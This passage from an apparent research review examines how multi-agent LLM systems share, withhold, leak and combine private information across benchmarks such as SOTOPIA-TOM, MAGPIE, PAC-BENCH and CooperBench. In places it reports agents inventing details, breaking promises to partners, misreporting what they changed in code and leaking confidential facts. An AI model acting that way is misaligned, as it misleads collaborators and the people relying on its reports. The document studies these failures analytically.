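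### Scoring what agents tell and ask

The layoff scenario comes from *SOTOPIA-TOM*, a benchmark of 160 workplace scenarios with three to five agents each. Every agent receives a list of facts it may share, a list of facts it must keep secret, and a map of which role probably knows about which subject. It can message everyone or send a direct message to chosen agents, and some of the facts it may share belong only in direct messages. The agent has to infer what to ask from a general aim, such as finding the earliest lawful date for the layoffs.

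For every fact that an agent needs, at least one other agent has it and may share it. Failing to obtain it is therefore an avoidable loss. GPT-5.2 reads each conversation and scores four things from 0 to 1:

- **Disclosure (D):** the share of its listed facts that an agent handles correctly, by telling the shareable ones through the right channel and keeping the secret ones.
- **Inquiry (I):** the share of the facts it needs that an agent deliberately requests from the right role, through the right channel.
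- **Privacy violations (V):** the number of serious leaks divided by the number of private facts in the scenario.
- **Efficiency (E):** how early an agent receives the facts it needs, going by the median fact.

The overall score for a scenario is (D × I × (1 − V) × E)^¼, so one poor result lowers it sharply. With D = 0.8, V = 0.05 and E = 0.95, increasing inquiry (I) from 0.3 to 0.8 raises the score from 0.68 to 0.87.

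The table shows results with an ordinary prompt and with the best of three prompts that add structured reasoning. The violations are for the ordinary prompt, and the message counts are averages over all prompts.

| Model | Overall, ordinary prompt | Overall, best prompt | Privacy violations | Messages per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 8.1% | 47 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.40 | 0.51 | 10.6% | 46 |
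| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.38 | 0.56 | 24.3% | 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 1.5% | 4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.20 | 0.33 | 3.5% | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.15 | 0.40 | 9.2% | 11 |

DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B had the lowest leak rates, but that isn't evidence that they can keep information private. They contributed little to the conversations, partly because they often failed to follow the required message format.

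GPT-4o improved most when it kept a running record of what each of the other agents knew and wanted, which raised its overall score from 0.15 to 0.40. A comparison tested whether thinking about the others mattered by having GPT-4o keep a similar record of its own plans instead, and this raised the score to 0.33. Most of the gain therefore came from keeping organized notes. Agents that recorded their own plans were better at asking than those that tracked the others, with inquiry scores of 0.33 and 0.27.

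### People ask more

Groups of three people played five randomly chosen scenarios under the same rules. They scored 0.84 overall and leaked nothing, while the best model, GPT-5, scored 0.62. The largest gap was in inquiry, where people scored 0.78. The best model on inquiry, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 0.32, and GPT-5 scored 0.29. The comparison is rough because people played only five scenarios, while the models' scores appear to cover all 160.

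GPT-5 was much faster than people, with an efficiency of 0.99 compared with their 0.67, which makes its low inquiry score seem less serious. An agent gets no credit for inquiry when another agent volunteers a fact before it asks, and GPT-5's agents evidently received many facts this way in the first few rounds. *SOTOPIA-TOM* reports that the agent never asked in 79.8% of failed inquiries, but some of those agents may not have needed to.

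Failing to ask for missing facts still does harm, even if the efficiency score doesn't reflect it. Efficiency depends on the median fact, so an agent can score nearly 1 without ever receiving some of the facts it needs. Across the models, almost all useful exchange of information happened by the fourth round, although conversations lasted about 18 rounds. An agent that still lacked a fact at that point had plenty of time to ask for it but usually didn't.

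### Whether keeping secrets costs success

*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati et al., 2025) tested 200 negotiations among three to seven agents. In one, a power company, a public official, a solar firm and an environmental group have to agree on a plan for at least 400 megawatts of renewable energy. The official knows that a secret data center will raise demand by 15%, and has signed an agreement not to reveal it. During the talks, the official's agent tells the power company that a "new mega project" is coming.

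Even when the prompt listed what to keep secret, agents gave away between 25.0% (GPT-5) and 56.0% (GPT-4) of their private facts. When they had to judge for themselves what was sensitive, they gave away 35.1% to 61.4%. Most leaks were hints like the official's. With explicit instructions, GPT-5 fully revealed only 5.0% of its private facts.

The agents rarely reached a deal, which required all of them to accept the same proposal within ten rounds. No model reached one in more than 13.5% of negotiations, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never did. The sample may be smaller than 200 negotiations, because four of the published rates (5.3%, 6.6%, 7.9% and 9.2%) don't correspond to whole numbers out of 200 but do match 4, 5, 6 and 7 out of 76.

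Juneja and colleagues also scored the last proposal in each negotiation by how many requirements it met, whether or not anyone had accepted it. They found that these scores tended to rise with leakage, and they interpret this as a trade-off between privacy and success. But GPT-5 leaked the least and generally had the highest task scores, so a better model can evidently improve on both. It is unclear how many failures were avoidable, because the scenarios are designed to have a solution if everyone knows the private facts, but agents may not be able to find it while keeping those facts secret.

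Running the same task with and without privacy rules measures more directly how much secrecy hurts performance. *PAC-BENCH* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this with 100 tasks in which two companies' agents produce something together, such as a schedule. In both versions, the agents hold different information from each other. The table shows how often the agents met every requirement, averaged over four partners for each starting agent.

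| Agent that starts | Task done, no privacy rules | Task done, with privacy rules | Task done and secrets kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 81.8% | 71.3% | 54.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.0% | 41.3% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.3% | 46.3% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.8% | 33.3% | 19.8% |

With privacy rules, the two stronger models lost about ten points each, while the two weaker ones did slightly better. On a measure that gives partial credit, all four lost between 3 and 8 points. The rules therefore lower scores modestly on average. Agents also often finish the task but break the rules, which is a bigger problem than the lower scores.

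Leaking didn't seem to help the stronger models. If the columns count the same runs, GPT-5.1 completed 73% of the tasks in which the agents kept their secrets and 65% of those in which they leaked. (The Qwen figures can't all be right. With GPT-5.1 as its partner, it completed 64% of tasks and kept secrets in 71%, so it must have done both in at least 35%, but the table in the paper lists 30%.)

In the transcripts, some agents leaked private information in their first few messages, while others were so vague that their partners kept asking for clarification. Of the failures that Park, Kim and colleagues sampled, 41% came from agents that made up a detail instead of saying that they couldn't share the real one.

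*SOTOPIA-TOM* offers some evidence that an agent can get better at both sharing information and keeping secrets. When a second model call advised GPT-4o before each turn, its disclosure score rose from 0.44 to 0.52 and privacy violations fell from 9.2% to 1.9%. But the disclosure score also includes credit for keeping secrets, so the drop in violations could explain part of the rise.

The measured rate of leaks also depends on where researchers look. *AgentLeak* (2026) reports that 27.2% of final outputs from teams of agents exposed private data, compared with 43.2% from single agents, so a company that checked only final outputs would think teams were safer. Counting the teams' internal messages and shared memory as well raised their figure to 68.9%.

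### Guessing what others hide

An agent can reveal private information without stating it. *AgentSense* (Mou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) turned film and television scripts into 1,225 scenarios, 363 of which involve private information. After a conversation, each agent answers multiple-choice questions about what the others were hiding. GPT-4o did best, with 76.9% correct.

On a sample of 100 questions, GPT-4o was right 62% of the time from the opening information alone, before anyone spoke. If the sample is typical, the conversation added only about 15 points. In one example, a character has found a photograph of a friend at a gym and has to guess whether the friend's secret is a pet monkey, a part-time job, a gym course or a visit to colleagues.

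Mou and colleagues measure how well a "defender" keeps a secret by how often the other agent guesses wrong. They conclude that most models defend badly, with scores of very roughly 0.20 to 0.35. But GPT-4o guesses right 62% of the time without any conversation, so even a defender that said nothing would score only about 0.38 against it.

*Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in a well-known negotiation test. Six parties with private preferences negotiate five issues about a sports complex in a harbor. One party proposes the final deal, which passes if it is good enough for at least five of the six, including the two with a veto. The study also includes a version in which the proposing agent works alone and never hears from the others.

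Communication made no visible difference. GPT-4o mini found an acceptable deal in 8 of 10 runs when six agents talked, and in 9 of 10 when a single agent answered once. Random guessing doesn't explain these results, because only 77 of the 720 possible deals were acceptable. An agent can infer most of the parties' preferences from the public descriptions. For example, the Environmental League would obviously rather improve the local ecology than damage it permanently. A good score on this test is therefore weak evidence that agents can learn from each other.

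### Why a lost game does not show what went wrong

Social-deduction games, in which some players have secret roles and lie about them, seem like a natural test of inference. In Werewolf, three of nine players are werewolves who kill someone each night, and the rest try to identify them and vote them out during the day. The witch, who is on the villagers' side, can also poison a player.

The win rate doesn't distinguish between the reasons an agent playing a villager might vote out an innocent player. The agent may have had no good evidence against the werewolves, or it may have misread the evidence. It may have correctly identified a werewolf but followed the crowd. Or the game software may have been unable to read the model's reply and substituted another move. Any of these can cause the villagers to lose. They can also lose after a good vote because a teammate blunders later.

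Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, tried to tell these apart by logging beliefs. From the events that a player can see, a program estimates the probability that each of the others has each role. Each new piece of evidence changes the estimate by

new log-odds = old log-odds + w × d × c,

where w is the weight of that kind of event, d is the direction in which it points, and c is the credibility of its source. For example, say that a player has a 37.5% chance of being a werewolf and someone accuses them, with w = 2 and d = 1. If the accuser's credibility is 0.8, the estimate rises to 75%. If it is only 0.2, the estimate rises to 47%.

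If the log gives a high probability to a player who is a werewolf, and the agent votes for someone else, the evidence was available and the agent didn't act on it. A wrong vote is much less informative if the log gives everyone about the same probability. The weights are set by hand, though, and the program is separate from the language model. The log therefore records what a player could reasonably have inferred, which may differ from the model's own view.

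Across 1,080 games with a DeepSeek model, the villagers' side won 20.5% of games when no agent saw the program's estimates and 39.0% when all of them did. This gain is hard to attribute to better inference by the villagers. In the logs, agents acted against the program's top suspect only about 21% of the time, and the villagers' side won less often when only it saw the estimates (25.3%) than when only the werewolves saw them (31.3%).

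Gao and colleagues do not determine the cause. Their records make technical failure unlikely, since no model calls failed and the software had to substitute a move in only 0.24% of decisions in the games where everyone saw the estimates. The witches' use of poison also changed. In 200 games without the estimates, witches poisoned 29 players, 22 of them innocent. With the estimates, they poisoned 11, 4 of them innocent.

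### What full information would add

*SOTOPIA-TOM*, *MAGPIE* and *AgentSense* have no condition in which every agent sees everything, so they measure how well agents handle information asymmetry but not how much it lowers performance. When agents have private information to protect, such a condition would also change the task, because there is nothing to protect if the others already know it. Even *PAC-BENCH* measures the effect of the privacy rules, not the effect of dividing the information.

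Sotopia showed that bargaining suits a matched comparison better, but its deal rates of 94% for scripts and 30% for separate agents don't indicate who got good terms. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) measured the terms directly in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. A buyer and a seller, each with private priorities, negotiate ten features of a car purchase, such as price, delivery date and warranty. Neither side, one side or both received a ranked summary of the other's priorities, with 100 negotiations per condition.

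On a scale where 0 is an agent's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal contract, the two sides' scores added up to 1.096 when neither knew the other's priorities and 1.148 when both did, a gain of under 5%. When only the seller knew the buyer's priorities, the buyer did better and the seller did worse. The agents' written reasoning shows that they usually understood what the other side wanted but gave it away without demanding enough in return. The final price depended more on the first offer than on either side's priorities.

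A small performance gap can therefore mean either that agents cope well without the missing information or that they can't use it when they have it. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) could separate the two by comparing four conditions. In the first, a negotiating agent has to infer the other side's type from its offers and messages. In the second, it also receives the best possible probability estimate of that type, and in the third it learns the true type. In the fourth, a program that knows the rules of the simulation makes the decisions instead. Improvement from the first condition to the second would point to poor inference, and improvement from the third to the fourth would point to poor decisions.

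Evaluators can also keep the information private and compare agents with an ideal bargainer who knows no more than they do. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) does this for supply contracts, where theory predicts that rational parties will agree within two rounds whenever both can gain. More capable models captured more of the available gain and were better at avoiding contracts that left them worse off. Some of the loss in bargaining with private information is therefore avoidable.

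## Shared coding work and recorded failures of multi-agent systems

Researchers built most of these tests to study missing information, so they may exaggerate how often it causes problems. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines more ordinary work by having pairs of agents add features to real open-source software. Other researchers have read transcripts from existing multi-agent systems and recorded whatever went wrong.

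### Two features in one codebase

One CooperBench task uses Jinja2, a template engine for Python. Jinja2's "groupby" filter sorts a list into groups, such as users by city. One agent has to add an option that controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same group, while the other adds an option to reverse the order of the groups. Both options belong in the same function definition, so the agents' changes can easily conflict.

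Each agent sees only the description of its own feature and works on its own copy of the code. It can message its partner at any time and take up to 100 actions. When both have finished, software merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes every test.

The benchmark has 652 tasks of this kind, from 12 libraries in four programming languages. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines. For every group of features, the researchers wrote code that implements them all together and passes the tests, so a solution always exists. Private information here also includes code that the partner is still writing, whereas in the evacuation problem each agent's private information is one fact that never changes.

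In the comparison condition, one agent implements both features. The table shows the share of tasks solved, calculated from the published counts.

| Model | One agent | Two agents | Gap in points | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 28.1% | 20.2 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.8% | 21.3 | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% | 22.2 | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6% | 13.3% | 8.3 | 38% |
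| Qwen3-30B | 6.3% | 4.6% | 1.7 | 27% |

Khatua and colleagues report the average loss as 30% in one place and 41% in another, and as about 50% for the leading models. The loss calculated from the counts is 46% across all five models, or 15 percentage points. The 41% figure weights every difficulty level equally, regardless of how many tasks it contains.

The single agent has both descriptions, but it also has only one copy of the code, so it never has to merge anything. The gap between the single agent and the pairs therefore combines the effect of missing information with the difficulty of fitting two agents' work together. Testing pairs that could read both descriptions, or each other's code, would have helped to separate these effects.

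On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. The larger teams presumably had more features to build, which would lower their scores anyway. But the decline was steeper than it would be if each feature had an independent 83% chance of success, in which case pairs would succeed about 69% of the time, teams of three 57% and teams of four 47%.

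People can do this kind of work under the same constraints. In the version Khatua and colleagues presented at the COLM conference in October 2026, pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks and agents solved three. Even if the comparison covers only ten tasks, a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. The best models also failed about half the time when each agent could implement its own feature alone. Most of the loss therefore seems avoidable.

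### Agreeing on where to write but not what

The two agents working on Jinja2 exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, almost all about which lines each would edit. The first agent's option was supposed to ignore case by default. To avoid a collision, the second agent added both options to its own copy, but it announced the opposite default for the first agent's option. Neither agent noticed the discrepancy, and the task failed.

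Khatua and colleagues conclude that agents are good at agreeing on where to make changes but neglect what the changes should do. The prompt may have encouraged this. It required agents to prevent merge conflicts (overlapping edits that the software can't combine) and asked them to share exact line ranges, but it gave much less instruction about agreeing on how the code should behave.

The researchers also ran the pairs with messaging switched off. Average success was about the same, at 17.6% without messages and 17.1% with them, but this result depends on how the software merges the code. It first tries an ordinary merge, then a merge that keeps both sides of every conflict, and finally a small model trained to resolve conflicts. With the ordinary merge alone, messages raised GPT-5's success from 13.9% to 20.4% and Claude's from 12.3% to 16.7%. The later steps recovered more of the work by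 pairs without messaging, which cancelled the advantage.

Agents' early messages also seemed to matter. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs in which an agent's first message contained a plan, compared with 51.5% of other runs.

### Information that arrives and goes unused

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed transcripts by hand and assigned each a main cause:

- In 42%, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, and the other acted as if it hadn't.
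- In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised.
- In 26%, communication itself broke down, for example because an agent never answered a direct question.

In one exchange that Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) also describes, an agent warned its partner not to add a section of code because it would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's part. The merged program kept the partner's version, which was wrong.

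Only the third cause closely resembles the evacuation problem, where groups fail because facts never come up. By this count, about three quarters of the failures came after an agent told its partner what it planned to do. The sample is small, though, so the true share of communication breakdowns could plausibly be from 16% to 40%.

Many of these runs might have failed anyway. Across the five models, pairs failed 2,701 of 3,260 runs, and single agents failed 2,220 of 3,260. Up to 82% of the pairs' failures could be on tasks that a single agent also failed. The transcript of such a run can contain an ignored warning or a broken promise that did not affect the result.

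Agents working in separate copies of the code also have no easy way to check whether a partner has done what it promised. In one case, an agent reported that it had added two parameters to a function, but the merged code contained only one of them. Its partner could have asked it to paste the new line into a message.

According to Stanford HAI, the researchers believe training, rather than better prompts, can solve the problem. Their attempts to improve the prompt brought only marginal gains. All five models date from 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed since.

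### Seven existing systems

Khatua and colleagues chose features that were likely to conflict, and the reference solutions do conflict in 77% of the tasks. Transcripts from systems that other people built for their own purposes provide less selective evidence. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 transcripts from seven such systems for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, including ChatDev, whose agents play the staff of a software company.

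They developed a list of 14 kinds of failure from a close reading of 150 transcripts. Human annotators who applied the list agreed well, with a κ of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A model judge then labelled most of the collection. Three of the labels concern information that one agent has and another needs:

| Kind of failure | Share of all recorded failures |
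|---|---|
| Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.90% |
| Failing to ask for clarification | 6.80% |

In one example of withholding, a supervising agent tells a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent reads in the documentation that the username should be a phone number but doesn't tell the supervisor, and the login fails. A reader could also blame the supervisor for not asking, so whether the failure is labeled as withholding or as failing to ask depends partly on which agent the annotator holds responsible.

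Together the three labels cover less than a tenth of the recorded failures. Missing information could be a bigger problem than this suggests, because the figures are shares of failures and one transcript can contain several. If 100 transcripts contained 500 failures and five of those were withholding, withholding would make up 1% of the failures but could affect 5% of the transcripts.

Tasks in systems like these also give agents less to withhold than a test that gives every agent a secret fact. Work usually starts from a single request, and private information arises only when one agent reads or discovers something. A judge can recognize withholding only if the transcript shows that the agent had the information.

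The percentages describe systems running on models from 2025 or earlier, so they are best treated as historical. The list of failures has remained more useful, and later researchers have applied it to other models.

### Later counts

*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applies the same 14 labels to conversations between agents running on three small open-weight models, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. The tasks come from HiddenBench and two other tests. Withholding appeared in 18.5% of conversations. This figure doesn't show that withholding has become more common since 2025, because it is a percentage of conversations rather than failures, and HiddenBench gives agents private facts by design.

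The same study labelled conversations again after training the models to collaborate. Coordination failures fell from 67.8% to 62.0% of conversations. Agents became less likely to ignore their teammates or proceed without asking for clarification, but the rate of withholding information stayed at 18.7%. At least by this judge's labels, the models learned to use what others told them but did not share more themselves.

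Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied 3,211 failed debates, in which several agents answer the same question, see each other's answers and try again. They found that the agents failed to recover from mistakes in 94.9% of the debates and made a faulty group decision in 83.4%. The 94.9% figure is less informative than it looks, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover.

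Their comparison with 500 successful debates is more useful. An annotating model that wasn't shown the outcome found at least one error in 91.2% of these debates.

| Kind of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong view of the problem | 8% | 60% |

Faulty reasoning was equally common in both groups, so finding it in the transcript of a failed debate doesn't explain the failure. Cemri and colleagues also found some of the kinds of failure they recorded in successful runs. Researchers who read only transcripts of failed runs can easily mistake a common, harmless error for the cause.

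Premature consensus distinguishes failures from successes, but it doesn't require information asymmetry. The agents in these debates generally start from the same question and still agree too early. Someone who sees early agreement in a company's logs therefore can't infer that the agents lacked each other's facts.

### From a recorded failure to its cause

Reading transcripts can uncover problems that nobody thought to test for, such as an agent that overwrites its partner's work after a warning, but finding the cause is harder. When *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite of tests for multi-agent systems, gave three additional model judges the same final responses and correct answers, the judges sometimes disagreed about what kind of failure had occurred. The study also found that failed runs often finish without any error signal, so searching logs for error messages will miss them.

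Complete public records of failed runs are scarce. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the only two collections that met its requirements. One of them, Who&When, has 184 failed runs in which a human annotator named the responsible agent and the decisive mistake. These runs, like the debates in Pitre and colleagues' study, come from benchmark questions, so they are poor evidence about agents that act for different people or companies, who may have secrets to keep.

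Even an accurate failure label may not show what part missing information played. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) cites a study of code-writing teams that placed three quarters of the failures at the boundary between the planning agent and the coding agent. The planner may have left out a requirement, the coder may have misread a complete plan, or the plan may have lacked enough detail for anyone to follow. Only in the first case did one agent clearly fail to pass on what it knew.

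The direct way to test whether missing information caused a failure is to run the same job again with that information supplied. In the phone example, someone would tell the supervisor about the correct username and see whether the task succeeds. Repeating this over many failures would show what share of them the information prevents. People who run working systems seldom do this, and some jobs, such as a negotiation with a real supplier, can't be repeated under the same conditions.

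Pitre and colleagues made a related comparison on two sets of questions that require several linked facts. Letting agents retrieve documents lowered the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%, while increasing the team from three to seven agents made no significant difference. But retrieval brings in facts that the whole team may have lacked, so the drop doesn't measure the harm done when only one agent has a fact.

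A team can also be compared with a single agent that has all the team's information. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites Xu and colleagues, who found that single agents with the same tools and retrieved documents often matched or beat multi-agent systems at much lower cost. When the two perform equally well, a gain from discussion may hide a loss from dividing the information, as it did in Wang and colleagues' task-allocation experiment.

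## Experiments that look for the failing step and try to repair it

Rerunning a failed job with the missing information supplied is difficult in a working company but easy in a benchmark. Researchers can also change one part of a team's work and leave the rest alone, which helps to locate the failure. In the evacuation problem, the agents have to get through five steps:

- noticing that the others may have heard something different;
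- asking what they have heard;
- telling them about the dam;
- combining the dam with the high river, which rules out the bridge;
- deciding on North Hill instead of the town that looked best at first.

Agents may score higher after a change because it does part of the task for them, even if they communicate no better.

### Asking agents to share, and sharing for them

Li and colleagues first changed only the prompt. On the three tasks that they also gave to people, GPT-4.1 scored 23.3% after discussion with the original prompt. Prompting the agents to reason step by step gave a similar score of 22.2%, and prompting them to be cooperative gave scores between 20.0% and 24.2%. Telling the agents that they held different information, so that they didn't have to notice this themselves, raised the score to 36.7%. Telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%, about halfway from the original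 score to the 73.3% that agents reached when given all the facts.

The figures are consistent with about 7, 11 and 14 successes in 30 sessions, so the first gain could easily be due to chance and the second is borderline.

A second experiment, on 18 tasks, tested forced disclosure, in which the software attached all of an agent's information to its first message, leaving the agent no choice about what to share. Two milder changes were tested on the same tasks.

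| Correct after discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% | 4.3% |
| With a summariser | 24.1% | 71.3% | – |
| Short structured exchange | 80.0% | 72.7% | 74.3% |
| Forced disclosure | 92.6% | 98.2% | – |

Once all the facts were in the conversation, the agents nearly always combined them and chose correctly. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents fail at getting facts into the conversation, not at reasoning about them.

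That is true for these tasks, but the benchmark's filter almost guarantees it by removing generated tasks whose facts GPT-4.1 couldn't combine. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often teams fail to combine facts in general. Gemini's 98.2% is somewhat better evidence, since Gemini wasn't used in the filtering.

Forced disclosure is useful for diagnosis, but it doesn't improve the agents' communication, because they no longer have to decide what to say. It can still be a practical fix when the facts are few, short and not confidential.

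The summariser is an extra agent that lists, after each round, what the group has said so far. It can't add a fact that nobody has mentioned, so it should help little if the agents' only failure is not sharing what they know. The result for GPT-4.1 roughly matched this. Gemini-2.5-Flash improved by 54 points, which suggests either that its agents had mentioned the facts and then lost track of them, or that they noticed from the list that their own fact was missing.

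The structured exchange is the most useful of the three because the agents still choose what to say. For two rounds, each agent gives one or two facts relevant to the decision and one reason the leading option may be wrong. Each then sums up the best evidence and the remaining doubts before voting.

An agent in the evacuation problem has eight facts and shares at most four of them this way. If it chose at random, it would include its private fact half the time, and all four private facts would be mentioned in only 6% of discussions. A success rate of 80% means agents usually picked their private fact, probably because they were asked for a reason against the leading option. The shared facts contain nothing against either town, so an agent looking for an objection has little to offer except its private fact.

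This is real communication, but it suits hidden profiles especially well. When the leading option is correct, the same request would bring out the arguments for a worse one.

### Adding a member who disagrees

Li and colleagues also told some members of each four-agent group to argue against the others. This mainly affects the last step, since it stops the group from settling too early.

| Dissenters | None | Two of four | All four |
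|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.3% | 34.2% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 33.3% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 36.1% | 25.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 88.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 66.7% | 63.9% | 50.0% |

Adding one dissenter raised GPT-4.1's score to 49.2%, a better result than with two or four, but cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's score from 88.9% to 30.6%. Dissent can give agents a reason to bring up a forgotten fact, but it also disrupts groups that were already doing well, so adding it without first testing the model is risky.

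Flash-Lite's 66.7% is further evidence that discussions were run differently in the 18-task experiment. If the dissent test used the same three tasks as the prompt tests, 66.7% on those three would put Flash-Lite's average over all 18 at 11% or more, but the reported average is 4.3%. The very low starting points may therefore make the repairs look more effective than they were.

### Choosing whom to ask

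An agent that has noticed a gap in its knowledge still has to choose whom to ask. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this choice in isolation in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* An agent received 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, and sent each to one of two partners. One partner was right 60% of the time and the other 50%, and the agent saw each partner's record so far.

In most of the 30 runs per model, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 settled on one partner, sometimes the worse one, within a few rounds and stayed with it. The standard UCB algorithm did better. It adds a bonus to each partner's average that shrinks as the partner answers more questions, so it keeps testing partners that have answered few.

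The agents clearly explored too little, but the mistake had little effect on their scores here. Always choosing the worse partner gives, on average, only five fewer correct answers out of 50 than always choosing the better one. Fifty questions are also too few to identify the better partner reliably. If an agent gave each partner 25 questions, the better one would score higher only about three times in four.

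Settling early is more harmful when partners hold different facts. In a second experiment, ten Qwen2.5-7B agents each held one passage of text, and only two passages helped answer the question. The helpful passages went to different agents each time. In each of five rounds, every agent chose one other agent and read its answer. An agent with neither helpful passage has a 22% chance of reaching someone who has one if it consults the same partner all five times, and a 72% chance if it picks one of its nine partners at random each round.

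The agents tended to keep consulting the same partner, even though they were prompted to balance trying new partners against returning to good ones. They did worse than agents that chose partners at random. In a group of four different models working on science questions, GPT-5 consulted the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions.

Choi and colleagues' remedy, MACE, chooses the agent's partner instead of leaving that choice to the language model. It predicts how useful each partner's answer will be from how much that answer differs from the agent's own, how much it differs from everyone else's, the partner's past success, and the round. It then adds a bonus for uncertainty, as UCB does. Agents using MACE chose better partners than agents choosing at random, and the learned weights also worked on a second set of questions without further feedback.

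MACE improves the choice of whom to consult but does not affect what agents ask or tell. It learns from questions with known answers and receives a numerical summary of every partner's last answer before choosing, which are advantages that many teams lack.

### Whether agents gather the facts but fail to combine them

Liu and colleagues conclude in *Silo-Bench* that agents actively exchange information and often collect enough of it, but then fail to turn it into a correct answer. This is almost the opposite of what Li and colleagues concluded. The main evidence in *Silo-Bench* is the gap between success rate and partial score, which were 62.0% and 88.0% for DeepSeek-V3.1 on the simplest tasks, such as finding the largest number. Liu and colleagues interpret the 26-point gap as information that the agents held but couldn't combine.

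The definition of the partial score doesn't support this. On the simplest tasks, the score is the share of agents whose answer is right, within some tolerance. Officially, a run succeeds only if every agent is right. If 62 runs in 100 succeed and the partial score averages 88, then about 68% of the agents in the other 38 runs must have had the right answer (62 + 0.68 × 38 ≈ 88). In many of those runs, at least one agent had combined the data correctly, but the answer didn't reach all the others.

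The published success rates may instead be the share of agents with exactly the right answer, as their averages suggest. In that case, the two scores differ only in tolerance, and the gap between them consists of near misses. An agent can narrowly miss a total because it added incorrectly, but also because it never received information from one of its teammates.

The 88.0% may also be wrong. DeepSeek's partial scores average 59% over the three levels of difficulty and 47% over the three ways of communicating, although both averages should cover the same runs.

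On the hardest tasks, large teams had a success rate of zero and partial scores of 8 to 16%. The partial score here measures how much of the answer is in the right order. An agent that received a tenth of the numbers and sorted them perfectly would score about 10%, so the low scores could result from agents failing to gather all the numbers.

The logs are better evidence. Liu and colleagues classified the failures in 301 runs, 148 of which did not succeed. A run can have more than one kind of failure.

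| Kind of failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| An agent answered before hearing from enough others | 112 |
| Agents submitted different answers | 90 |
| An agent had all the data and still got it wrong | 86 |

In one run, an agent contacted only 28 of the 100 agents and answered 208, when the right answer was 114. In another, an agent had all the information it needed but submitted 619 instead of 620. Agents often failed to combine information correctly, but in even more runs they stopped gathering it too early. Some of the calculation errors would also occur without a team, since a single model with all the data usually failed the hardest tasks at the largest size.

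The two benchmarks conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the failures found in each mostly occur at the step that its own tasks make difficult. In HiddenBench, the agents aren't told that their facts differ, but the answer is easy once they combine them. In Silo-Bench, the agents know that they must coordinate, but the calculation is long.

### Editing a conversation before the decision

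Editing a finished conversation gives a cleaner test of combining facts. Park and colleagues took the participants' messages from *TeamGym*, changed selected sentences, and had a model make the final decision again. In one version, they added correct inferences that combine facts, without adding new key facts or stating the final answer. In another, they removed sentences in which a participant had built on someone else's mistake, but left the original mistake.

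| Participants | Model that decides | Effect of adding correct inferences | Effect of removing repeated mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B | +14.6 points | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | GPT-5.5 | +5.7 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B | +17.7 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | GPT-5.5 | +8.2 | +7.6 |

Without the added inferences, the deciding model failed in 6 to 18% more cases, even though it had the same key facts. This is good evidence that models fail to combine facts in realistic material too. The effect was less than half as large when GPT-5.5 made the decision, presumably because it draws more of the inferences itself, so better models should have fewer of these failures.

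The edit makes the task easier because it supplies part of the correct reasoning. In a few cases, the added sentence combines only one key fact with the list of options, which may point quite directly to the answer.

The largest effect was on the tax problems, where removing messages from participants who had source documents but no key facts raised the deciding model's success rate from 21.2% to 68.9%. When those participants had no documents, removing their messages made no real difference (69.9% against 68.9%).

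The key facts were already in the conversation, so this loss happened after participants had shared them. Park and colleagues can't tell whether the extra messages contradicted the useful ones or only made them harder to notice. The edit is unrealistic as a repair because it requires knowing in advance which participants have the key facts.

They also tested the asking step in the finance problems where a coordinator's questions were too narrow. They kept the order of speakers fixed and added to each question a list of the topics the participant's facts covered, with an instruction to report on each one. The coordinator's extra disadvantage when one participant held most of the facts fell from 15.5 points to 5.9. This again helped by giving the coordinator something it lacked, an outline of what each participant knows.

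### Systems that steer the discussion

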